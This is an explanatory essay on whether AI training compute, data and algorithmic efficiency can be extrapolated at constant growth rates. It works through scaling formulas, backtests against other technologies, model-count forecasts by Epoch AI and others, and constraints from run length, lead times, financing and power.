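# Whether growth in AI training compute, data and algorithmic efficiency can be extrapolated, and how to test for constant rates

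## What is being extrapolated and what a constant rate means

Forecasts of AI progress often start from the inputs to training. Developers train a model by running large amounts of text or other data through a network and adjusting its parameters (internal numbers) until it predicts the data well. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) attributes progress in such models to the computing power used in training, the data, and the efficiency of the algorithms. All three have grown by large multiples in recent years, and many forecasters project them forward by assuming that each will keep multiplying by the same factor every year.

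### Compute, data and efficiency

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence training computation* (2025) defines as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers. A FLOP count is a total, not a measure of hardware speed. Epoch AI is a non-profit institute that keeps a public database of AI models. Its *Epoch Database Guide* includes in training compute both pretraining, the long first phase, and the finetuning that follows. Many of the database's compute figures are estimates. Epoch AI can, for example, estimate a total from a model's architecture by adding up the operations in each layer.

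Training data is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models on a text collection of 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word.

A simple formula connects the two quantities for language models built on the Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again, or 4N. Each token therefore costs about 6N operations, and the whole run costs

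C ≈ 6ND.

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so the formula puts its training data at a little under 300 billion tokens. The formula is approximate because Kaplan and colleagues left out the operations that depend on input length and the parameters that encode the vocabulary. Pearce and Song (2024) point out in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* that the later "Chinchilla" study did count the vocabulary parameters. These differences are small compared with a trend that spans many factors of ten.

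Because C ≈ 6ND, forecasts can't treat compute and data as separate trends. A developer with a fixed budget can train a larger model or use more tokens, so the growth of data depends on how developers divide their budgets between the two. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) shows that if the number of tokens per parameter is fixed, D grows as the square root of C. Compute growth of 5x a year then means data growth of about 2.2x a year. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any new budget into larger models, with D growing only as C to the power 0.27. Under that rule, the same growth in compute means data growth of only about 1.5x a year. The field has since moved towards the Chinchilla study's approach of scaling parameters and tokens equally. A change like this can break the trend in data even if compute keeps growing at a constant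 rate.

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure because it can't be counted directly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) defines one algorithm as twice as good as another if it reaches the same result with half the compute. The factor by which it reduces compute is called the compute-equivalent gain. To measure how fast efficiency grows, Ho and colleagues collected test results for more than 200 language models and fitted an equation in which the effective number of parameters or tokens is the actual number multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the date. The equation assumes a constant rate. Fitting it finds the best single rate for the whole period, which is not evidence that the pace in 2013 matched the pace in 2022.

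### A straight line on a log scale

A quantity grows at a constant rate when it multiplies by the same factor every year. The absolute steps are then anything but constant: at 5x a year, each year adds four times the whole of the previous year's total. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the curve into a straight line:

log C(t) = a + bt + error.

Here t is the date in years, a sets the height of the line, and b is its slope. The error term covers everything that puts a particular model above or below the line, including an unusually large budget or a mistake in the compute estimate. The growth rate is constant if b stays the same, even if models scatter around the line. A lasting jump in a would move the line up or down without changing the growth rate, but a forecaster who missed the jump would get every later level wrong.

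The line also depends on which models it includes. Most forecasts concern frontier models, those among the largest by training compute when they are released, but the cut-off varies. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, with data up to May 2024, uses the ten largest at each date, while the headline trend in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* uses the top five.

The same slope, b, can be expressed in several units. With base-10 logarithms, b is the number of orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, gained per year. The yearly growth factor is 10 to the power b, and the doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 / b. Epoch AI's current figure for frontier language models is growth of 5x a year, which equals 0.7 orders of magnitude a year or a doubling every 5.2 months.

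| Yearly factor | Doubling time (months) | Orders of magnitude a year | Total growth after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 12.0 | 0.30 | 32x |
| 3x | 7.6 | 0.48 | 243x |
| 4x | 6.0 | 0.60 | 1,024x |
| 5x | 5.2 | 0.70 | 3,125x |
| 6x | 4.6 | 0.78 | 7,776x |
| 15x | 3.1 | 1.18 | about 760,000x |

Doubling times make differences between growth rates look smaller than they are. Compute that doubles every six months grows 4x per year, and compute that doubles every 5.2 months grows about 5x per year. From the same starting point, the faster trend reaches about three times as much compute after five years, because the 5/4 ratio between the annual rates compounds. Epoch AI estimates growth of 5x per year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. Over five years, the top of that interval gives almost eight times as much compute as the bottom.

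Past data can't easily show whether compute grows 4x or 5x a year. Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3, released in May 2020, to GPT-4 in March 2023. Growth of 4x a year gave 1 × 10^25 FLOP and 5x gave 3 × 10^25, while its own estimate for GPT-4 was 2 × 10^25. For Google's Gemini Ultra, nine months later, the projections were 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25, against an estimate of 5 × 10^25. Over periods this short, both rates give projections within about a factor of two of the estimates. How much the difference between the rates matters depends on what is being forecast. An error of a factor of three in a future model's compute is large, but at 5x a year it shifts the model's expected arrival by only about eight months.

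### Effective compute

Forecasters often combine the inputs into one number, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year. On a log scale the slopes add, so 0.70 and 0.48 orders of magnitude a year make 1.18. Data is not a separate factor because training compute already accounts for the number of training tokens.

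In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three annual growth factors: 1.5x from better hardware for the money, 2.5x from rising investment and 3x from algorithms. The first two make up the growth of physical compute. The product is 11.25x a year, which they round down to 10x to be conservative. Over their ten-year projection, even this rounding lowers the total by a factor of about three. They also warn that the uncertainties in the separate factors compound.

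"Effective compute" has a narrower meaning in some papers. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) reports that effective compute doubles roughly every nine months, but this counts only the contribution of algorithms, with physical compute held fixed. Ho and colleagues give their doubling times in the same sense. Treating such a figure as the growth rate of the whole product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency leaves out the growth in physical compute.

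Multiplying the factors is safe only if each one does not depend on the others, and there is good reason to doubt that. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with historical improvements switched on one at a time and then together. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted efficiency gain of 21.7x, but the measured gain from the combination was 7.9x.

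Algorithms also overlap with compute, which is a bigger problem for the 15x figure than the overlap between one algorithm and another. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of the Transformer over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, grew from about 8x to 29x as they set higher performance targets, which take more compute to reach. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress would then be a by-product of larger training runs. If compute growth slowed, efficiency growth would slow too, and a forecast that lowered only the compute factor would still be too high.

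A gain that varies with scale also makes the measured rate depend on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that share one modern design, a Transformer in which only part of the network works on each token. The efficiency of the series appears to rise by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not when measured against an ordinary Transformer, because the saving over the ordinary Transformer is 2x at every size. The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the figures for frontier scale are themselves extrapolated. Whatever the exact figures, a rate such as "3x a year" has no definite meaning without a stated baseline algorithm and scale.

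### Three claims under one phrase

People who say that AI inputs grow at a constant rate may mean that the rate has been constant, that it will stay constant, or that constant growth in inputs brings constant progress in what AI systems can do. These claims need different evidence.

Past data can be tested statistically for a constant rate, but whether the rate will stay constant depends on causes such as how much investors will spend and how much electricity a data centre can obtain. A good fit to the past settles that question only if those causes persist. Epoch AI's analysis of data to May 2024 combines the two questions when it calls 4–5x a year both an accurate description of recent growth and likely to hold in the near future, provided no new bottlenecks or large breakthroughs intervene. Bengio and colleagues mention one trend that lasted and one that did not. Under Moore's law, the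 computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades, while the speed of passenger aircraft climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots. A forecast doesn't require a constant rate over the whole past, because someone who accepts that growth slowed in 2018 can still project the rate since then.

Predicting capability from inputs relies on scaling laws, the observed regularities between the resources used in training and the resulting performance. Kaplan and colleagues measured loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token, and found that it is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05 when budgets are well divided. Under that law, compute growth of 5x a year cuts the loss by about 8% a year. That rate is constant, but loss doesn't directly measure how useful a model is. Bengio and colleagues caution that scaling laws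 are empirical regularities that may fail beyond the observed range. They also cite GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though its technical gains were in line with the laws. Genewein and colleagues think that continued exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, or anything in between.

What counts as a constant rate depends partly on the measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number for each model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon, which is the length of task, timed on skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Steady progress means adding the same number of points each year on the ECI, but doubling at regular intervals on the time horizon. *Task-Completion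 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the evaluation group METR keeps up to date, accordingly fits an exponential. The same models could therefore show linear growth on one measure and exponential growth on the other without contradiction. Either measure can still serve as a check on the inputs. Epoch AI computes the ECI from benchmark results alone, with no assumption about a model's compute or release date, so a bend in the index would be an independent finding.

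Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate. Views about the inputs divide the same way. Some people think recent growth rates are the best available guide to the coming years. Others expect growth to slow as money, power, chips or data become harder to add at the same pace. Still others expect growth to speed up, chiefly because AI systems will do more and more of the research that improves them.

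## The case for extrapolating recent rates

One reason to extrapolate recent rates is that training compute kept growing fast while much else in AI changed. The Transformer arrived in 2017, and around 2020 language models caught up in scale with the largest systems of other kinds. Developers moved through several generations of Nvidia chips, and OpenAI, Google and xAI each had the largest known training run at different times. Epoch AI found similar growth within individual companies. Up to May 2024, the compute used to train their largest models grew about 5x a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and 7x a year at Meta, with 90% confidence intervals that together run from 3x to 10x. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) justifies projections to 2030 partly by noting that the trends stayed fairly stable through major shifts in the field over 15 years.

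On this view, a forecaster who predicts a different rate needs a specific reason. The fact that exponential growth must end some day isn't enough, because it was just as true in 2015 and doesn't help predict when growth will end. Epoch AI recommends 4–5x a year as a baseline before considering bottlenecks or speed-ups. Forecasters can then adjust it for a known shortage of power or chips.

Genewein and colleagues argue that compute growth has been steady enough over the last decade to forecast by extrapolation. They divide physical compute into computing power per dollar, which has risen about 1.5x a year for six decades, and investment, which has grown 2.5x a year for only one. Together these give 3.75x a year, close to the 4x that Genewein and colleagues cite for the largest training runs. On a log scale, about 70% of that growth comes from investment, which has the shorter record and will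 meet financial limits first.

### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

Epoch AI projected training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra at growth rates of 4x and 5x a year. Over the 2.8 years to GPT-4, these rates multiply GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP by about 48 and 90. Over the 3.5 years to Gemini Ultra, they multiply it by roughly 130 and 290. The table adds two other rates that Epoch AI found in data from before GPT-3, and extends the projections at all four rates to Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

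| Growth from GPT-3 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x a year | 8 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^26 |
| 4x a year | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 5x a year | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^27 |
| 6.9x a year | 7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^27 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of actual compute | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |

The 4x and 5x rows come close to the estimates for all three models, but those rates weren't available in 2020. Epoch AI derived them from data up to May 2024, which include GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so the first two columns mostly show that the trend fits data used to calculate it.

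A forecaster with data only up to mid-2020 would have had to choose which models to count. From 2010 to mid-2020, training compute grew 3.2x a year (90% interval 2.7x to 3.8x) across all notable models, Epoch AI's category for models that are highly cited, state of the art, widely used or historically important. Among frontier models it grew 6.9x a year (5.9x to 8.0x). The intervals don't overlap, so more data of the same kind would not have settled which rate to use. By December 2023, the projections from the two rates differed by a factor of about 15, at 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI concedes that a projection from the earlier data would have been much more uncertain.

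Gemini Ultra falls inside that range, but I am wary of counting this as a success. The frontier rate was the natural choice for predicting the largest models, and at 6.9x a year it overshoots Gemini Ultra more than fivefold and Grok 4 about twelvefold.

 Frontier growth slowed around 2018, according to Epoch AI's later tests, and the faster early years pulled the average up.

The compute estimates are too rough to distinguish 4x growth from 5x growth. Epoch AI grades its figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra as low-precision. The Gemini Ultra figure combines hardware details with an inference from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this kind of inference on models with known compute, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is more than the factor of two between the 4x and 5x projections for Gemini Ultra.

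Grok 4 is a fairer test because it came out after Epoch AI had published the 4–5x range. Growth from Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10^25 FLOP over 19 months would give 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 4x a year and 6.4 × 10^26 at 5x. The estimate for Grok 4, 5 × 10^26, falls within that range and implies growth of 4.3x a year. However, Epoch AI inferred Grok 4's training resources from those of its predecessor, Grok 3, and from assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up, and it warns that xAI's public statements are often vague.

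The result also depends on when the test ends. Growth is more than 6x a year if the test ends in February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3, which was trained with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. It is only about 2.4x a year if the test ends in July 2026, when Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. That lower figure could be too low, because developers now publish fewer training details and a larger run could have gone unreported. Epoch AI's trend for the top five language models depends less on the timing of a single release, and Epoch AI still estimates it at 5x a year since 2020.

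A sharper test is whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, a question on which RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) invites predictions. If training compute grows 4–5x a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach 10^27 FLOP around the start of 2026, almost a year and a half before the deadline. If the deadline passes without such a run, the record for training compute will have fallen well behind the trend.

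The largest model is no longer always the best one, which complicates capability forecasts. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT release was roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and another such step would have required about 10^27 FLOP to pretrain GPT-5. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI sees this as part of a wider pattern of compute for state-of-the-art models growing more slowly than observers expected, though its best guess is that later GPT models will use more. A forecaster who correctly predicted the record for training compute in 2025 could still have been wrong about how much the leading product used.

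### Backtests of other technologies

Three models are a small sample, but other technologies offer many more exponential trends that someone could have extrapolated. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used these trends to measure how wrong such forecasts tend to be. They took yearly costs for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer, and made every forecast the data allowed up to 20 years ahead, basing each one only on the five yearly changes before its starting point. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

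Their model differs from a straight line fitted to all the data. A fitted line treats each departure from trend as temporary, so an unusually cheap year has no effect on the next. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and n is a random shock with standard deviation σ. A shock in one year shifts every later year, so the forecast starts from the latest observation and adds the average past change for each year ahead, much as Epoch AI started from GPT-3.

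Two things can make the forecast wrong. The first is the shocks still to come. Over a horizon of τ years there are τ of them, and if they are independent their variances add up to σ²τ. The other is the estimate of μ. An average of m past yearly changes has variance σ²/m, and the forecast multiplies any mistake in that average by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent in the simplest case, so the total forecast variance is

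σ²τ + σ²τ²/m = σ²(τ + τ²/m).

Solar panels show the size of the effect. From 33 past changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated that the price fell by about 10% a year, with σ = 0.15. For a forecast from 2013 to 2030, τ is 17 and the bracket is 17 + 289/33, or 25.8. Multiplying by 0.15² gives a variance of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.76. The expected change in log price is −1.7, which takes the price from $0.82 per watt to about $0.15. The price would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013 only if the forecast missed by at least 2.2 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 1%.

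That 1% is too low. In the backtests, squared errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks not being independent, since a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. When they let part of each shock carry over into the following year, the model matched the observed errors, and the chance of solar panels being no cheaper in 2030 rose to about 5%.

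Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4x to 6x a year for frontier language models covers uncertainty about the past growth rate, which is the τ²/m term in the formula, but leaves out future shocks. With five past changes and a five-year horizon, these two sources contribute equally to the variance, so a forecaster who used only the interval for the rate would leave out half of it. If, for example, σ for frontier compute were 0.2 orders of magnitude, the standard deviation after five years would be 0.2 × √10, or 0.63 orders of magnitude, a factor of about four in either direction. If squared errors were twice as large, as in the backtests, the factor would be nearly eight.

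The most encouraging result for extrapolation is that it worked without any knowledge of the individual technologies. Some of the 53 series contain clear breaks in trend, which Farmer and Lafond left in, and they concluded that such breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. They also note that, for several decades, expert forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by about a factor of three. A more detailed model does not necessarily help either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared extrapolation over time with Wright's law, under which cost depends on cumulative production, and found that the two methods usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

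There are reasons to discount this evidence for AI compute. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the full period, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to drop. There was also some evidence that progress was slower than predicted at horizons beyond 11 years. Technology costs also differ from training compute, which grows mainly because companies spend more each year.

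DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the data, became about 2.3x cheaper per year. Training compute's growth of 5x a year is nearly twice as fast on a log scale. Farmer and Lafond found that faster trends had larger shocks, with σ rising by about 0.76 for each unit of yearly log improvement. If something similar holds for training compute, its forecasts should have wider error bars than those for most of the 53 technologies.

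### How forecasters allow for uncertainty

Forecasters who extrapolate AI compute usually publish ranges. Two forecasts from 2025 estimate how many models will exceed compute thresholds. This matters because the EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of models above 10^25 FLOP.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, project the total compute available for AI and then divide it among models of different sizes. Training compute in Epoch AI's database grew 6.3x a year from 2017 to 2023, while a separate forecast of chip supply and use gave 3.4x. They combined the two into a growth rate of 4.1x a year for total compute, giving the lower figure three times the weight, which they call a subjective choice. They then ran the projection 1,000 times, adding random noise to the growth rate and varying other inputs, such as the share of each year's training compute that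 goes to the largest model.

Kumar and Manning's 90% interval for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP, with a median of 81. The noise they added to the growth rate has a standard deviation of 0.5, so most runs use a rate between about 3x and 5x a year. The historical rate of 6.3x is more than four standard deviations above the centre of that range. The published interval therefore allows almost no chance that growth will continue at the rate found in the data the forecast extrapolates. Kumar and Manning also report results for other weightings.

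Their check against the past is weak. All 24 counts they tested for 2020 to 2023 fell within the model's 90% intervals, but they had fitted the model to data that included those years (2017 to 2023). Twelve counts covered models above fixed thresholds such as 10^25 FLOP, and in four of those 12 both the prediction and the actual count were zero. The other 12 covered models within a set distance of the largest. Epoch AI ran a more demanding test on its own model by withholding later data. Using data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 with an average error of 5 across four thresholds. With data only up to 2019, before GPT-3, its average error was 8.5.

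Epoch AI accounts for uncertainty with separate scenarios as well as intervals. The scenarios differ in how much developers invest in the largest training run, how many notable models appear each year and how many of those come close to the largest.

| Scenario | Cost of largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
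| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters already under construction and investment then levels off, perhaps because AI progress is disappointing. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and pay for far larger clusters. Each scenario has its own 80% interval, which covers uncertainty about hardware prices, the length of training runs and how compute is divided among models. Separate scenarios show which assumption produces which outcome, but Epoch AI assigns them no probabilities, so the range from 61 to 528 isn't a confidence interval.

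Even the median scenario departs from pure extrapolation. An earlier version had a $300 billion cluster in 2030, but Epoch AI cut this to $200 billion after calculating that all the training runs together would need an unreasonable amount of electricity. Spending on the largest cluster was about $3 billion at the start of 2025, so reaching $200 billion five years later requires growth of about 2.3x a year, compared with a historical trend of about 3x. Proponents of extrapolation say forecasts should be adjusted in this way, based on a specific constraint whose effect can be quantified.

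The two forecasts extrapolate from the same database but soon diverge. For the end of 2026, Kumar and Manning's median is 24 models above 10^26 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's 30. For the end of 2027, Epoch AI forecasts about 80, while Kumar and Manning forecast 47, with an interval of 27 to 81. Forecasters who extrapolate still have to make several choices, including which series to project and how to divide the total.

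### Shared expectations and Moore's law

Some people think a trend can continue because everyone plans around it, and Moore's law is the usual example. A chip maker that expected its rivals to double their transistor counts in two years had to aim for the same target, and its suppliers had to have the equipment ready, so the expectation helped bring about the doubling. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, describes Moore's law as a coordination device and argues that AI developers similarly organise themselves around repeated efficiency gains.

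This argument is partly right over short periods. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so companies must commit money now based on the growth they expect. Once they have the capacity, they have a strong incentive to use it. But this momentum lasts only about as long as the construction already under way. Epoch AI's conservative scenario fully includes this momentum, and investment still levels off afterwards.

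The comparison with the chip industry is weaker over longer periods. The chip industry had one target and one timetable, whereas Lu acknowledges that AI has no single accepted pace. Two of the trends Lu cites would set very different paces. Algorithmic efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months from 2012 to 2019, while the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in about two years, halving roughly four times a year. Lu notes that these trends measure different things and can't be compared directly. This also means that developers could not all be coordinating on them. The hundredfold step in compute between GPT models was the nearest thing to a public timetable, and OpenAI abandoned it with GPT-5 when it found a better use for its resources.

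Lu's central claim is also conditional: efficiency must keep doubling if AI scaling is to continue despite diminishing returns. That may well be true, but it is not evidence that the industry will achieve those doublings. Lu adds that Moore's law worked as a coordination device because semiconductor physics made repeated doublings plausible for a long time.

Farmer and Lafond's data allow a rough test of whether a shared target makes progress steadier. Transistor costs were steadier than expected given how fast they fell. The relation Farmer and Lafond found between speed and volatility predicts yearly shocks with a standard deviation of about 0.40, and the actual figure was 0.24. DRAM, the memory chips made by the same industry, was no steadier than expected, with a predicted figure of 0.36 and an actual one of 0.38. Many of the other technologies, such as polystyrene and vinyl acetate,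 also improved at a roughly exponential rate, though their makers had no famous law to follow.

Expectations could also slow the trend. If investors came to believe that larger training runs no longer paid off, each company would have less reason to fear that its rivals were building bigger clusters, and so less reason to build its own. Shared expectations make existing growth more persistent, but they give a forecaster little reason to expect any particular rate, such as 5x a year, to last until 2030.

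## The case that growth will slow

The compute in a training run depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast the chips are and how long the run lasts. People who expect a slowdown think runs will soon stop getting longer and developers will struggle to keep adding chips at the current pace. Slower growth in compute would also hold back improvements in algorithmic efficiency, because researchers need compute to test new ideas.

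### How long a training run can last

Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x, based on 38 models). Longer runs give developers more compute from the same chips. But to finish by a given date, a longer run has to start earlier, with older chips and algorithms, and at some point that disadvantage outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

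*Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, a critique of this argument, sets out the calculation. Let T be the date when the run must finish, S the date when it starts, and H(S) the computing power that a dollar buys at the start. The total compute per dollar is then

F = (T − S) × H(S).

If H grows exponentially at a continuous rate g, the derivative of F with respect to S is H(S) × [g(T − S) − 1]. This equals zero when T − S = 1/g, so the best length for a run is 1/g. Epoch AI includes algorithms as well as hardware in g. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year and computing power per dollar 1.35x, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On current trends, frontier runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

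If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6x a year instead of 5x. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, either by building clusters faster or by spreading one run across several clusters.

Exceeding the limit reduces the result only gradually. In the formula, a 13-month run still gets 91% of the best possible result, and a 17-month run gets 74%. Slower algorithmic progress would also raise the limit, to about 12 months if efficiency grew only 2x a year. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run*, put the limit at just under 1.2 years if developers can upgrade their hardware during a run, and under three months if they can't. Run length will probably stop contributing to growth at some point, but these calculations can't predict the year with any confidence.

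### Longer waits for each step up

Once runs stop getting longer, more of the growth has to come from additional chips. Epoch AI argues that each increase will take longer than the last because larger projects have longer lead times, meaning the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. A company can rent a few thousand chips within days, but a much larger project may require a new power plant or chip factory.

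| Main constraint | Company's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

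Lead time grows by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in investment. Epoch AI expects investors to scale up in steps, checking the revenue from each before paying for the next, because nobody knows how much a much larger system will earn and a mistake could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Growth would then slow as lead times lengthen, though it needn't if investors started each project before the last was finished.

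In 2025, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion in a little over five years, around 2030. Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves the date to around 2035. The delay is this long, even though $1 trillion is less than 100 times $15 billion, because lead times accumulate. Suppose each 2.2x step takes one year plus all the lead time added since the start. The extra wait grows by about four months with each step, and the waits add up to about five years.

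The result is sensitive to the assumed lead times. Epoch AI concedes that lead times might lengthen by only four months per tenfold increase in compute. In the same calculation, that would move the trillion-dollar cluster to about 2032.

So far, growth in spending has sped up. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI's spending on compute is growing 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Investors have evidently funded each step before seeing the full return on the last. However, the longest lead times are still ahead. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and at 3x a year its spending would pass $300 billion in 2028. If chip supply at that scale requires new factories that take four to five years to build, construction would already have to be under way.

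The usual reply to the lead-time argument is that data centres can be built quickly, but reported construction times don't contradict the table, which already allows two to three years for very large sites. Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less, and xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the large sites that Epoch AI tracks. These times also exclude finding a site and planning the project, because Epoch AI starts counting at the first visible land clearing or construction.

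Lead times also slow the growth of a company's total compute before they slow the growth of its largest training run, because the company can give a larger share of its compute to training. In 2025, Epoch AI thought this could sustain 5x growth in training compute for another one to two years. Steady growth in the largest runs during that period would therefore not be strong evidence against the argument that lead times will slow growth.

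### Money

Much of the money for AI data centres comes from a few large technology companies. Epoch AI compared the capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their operations bring in. From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, capital expenditure grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. At those rates, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), spending had begun to exceed cash flow by the second quarter.

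Oracle crossed first, while Microsoft would not cross until the third quarter of 2028 on its current trend. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon had $1.2 billion left after capital expenditure in the 12 months to the first quarter of 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, even though its operating cash flow rose 30%.

All five companies are still profitable, so they can borrow, issue shares or draw on savings. But the amount they need from these sources would grow quickly. If both trends continued past the crossing point, these sources would have to cover 28% of capital expenditure after one year and 48% after two.

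Lenders have so far been willing to finance large AI projects. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in yearly revenue when it announced the project. Of that debt, $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A separate company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments service the debt. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the chip debt. Lenders provided the other $4.5 billion without a guarantee, but at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt.

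This is good evidence that a lack of money will not stop growth in the next year or so. It is weaker evidence for 2030, because the arrangement relies on suppliers that can afford to absorb a default. Broadcom and its partners hope to support more than 20 gigawatts of deployments through 2028. At the price of the first deal, that would require close to $700 billion of debt, and a fall in demand for AI could affect many of the loans at once.

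Over a longer period, the size of the economy limits total spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) expects worldwide capital expenditure on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. Each dollar buys about 30% more computing power every year, so 4x annual growth in compute requires spending to triple each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Otherwise, spending growth has to slow before the end of the decade, even if lenders remain confident.

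If spending levelled off, compute would keep growing, because companies would still add new chips to the ones they already own, and newer chips would do more work for the same price. But it would no longer grow exponentially at anything like the recent rate.

### Power and chips

Electricity limits where developers can build and how large a site can be. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At this rate, a record of 1 gigawatt would grow to 30 gigawatts in about four years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 gigawatts at about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of the United Kingdom's. The United States and China have much more generating capacity, but developers would probably have to divide that load among many sites.

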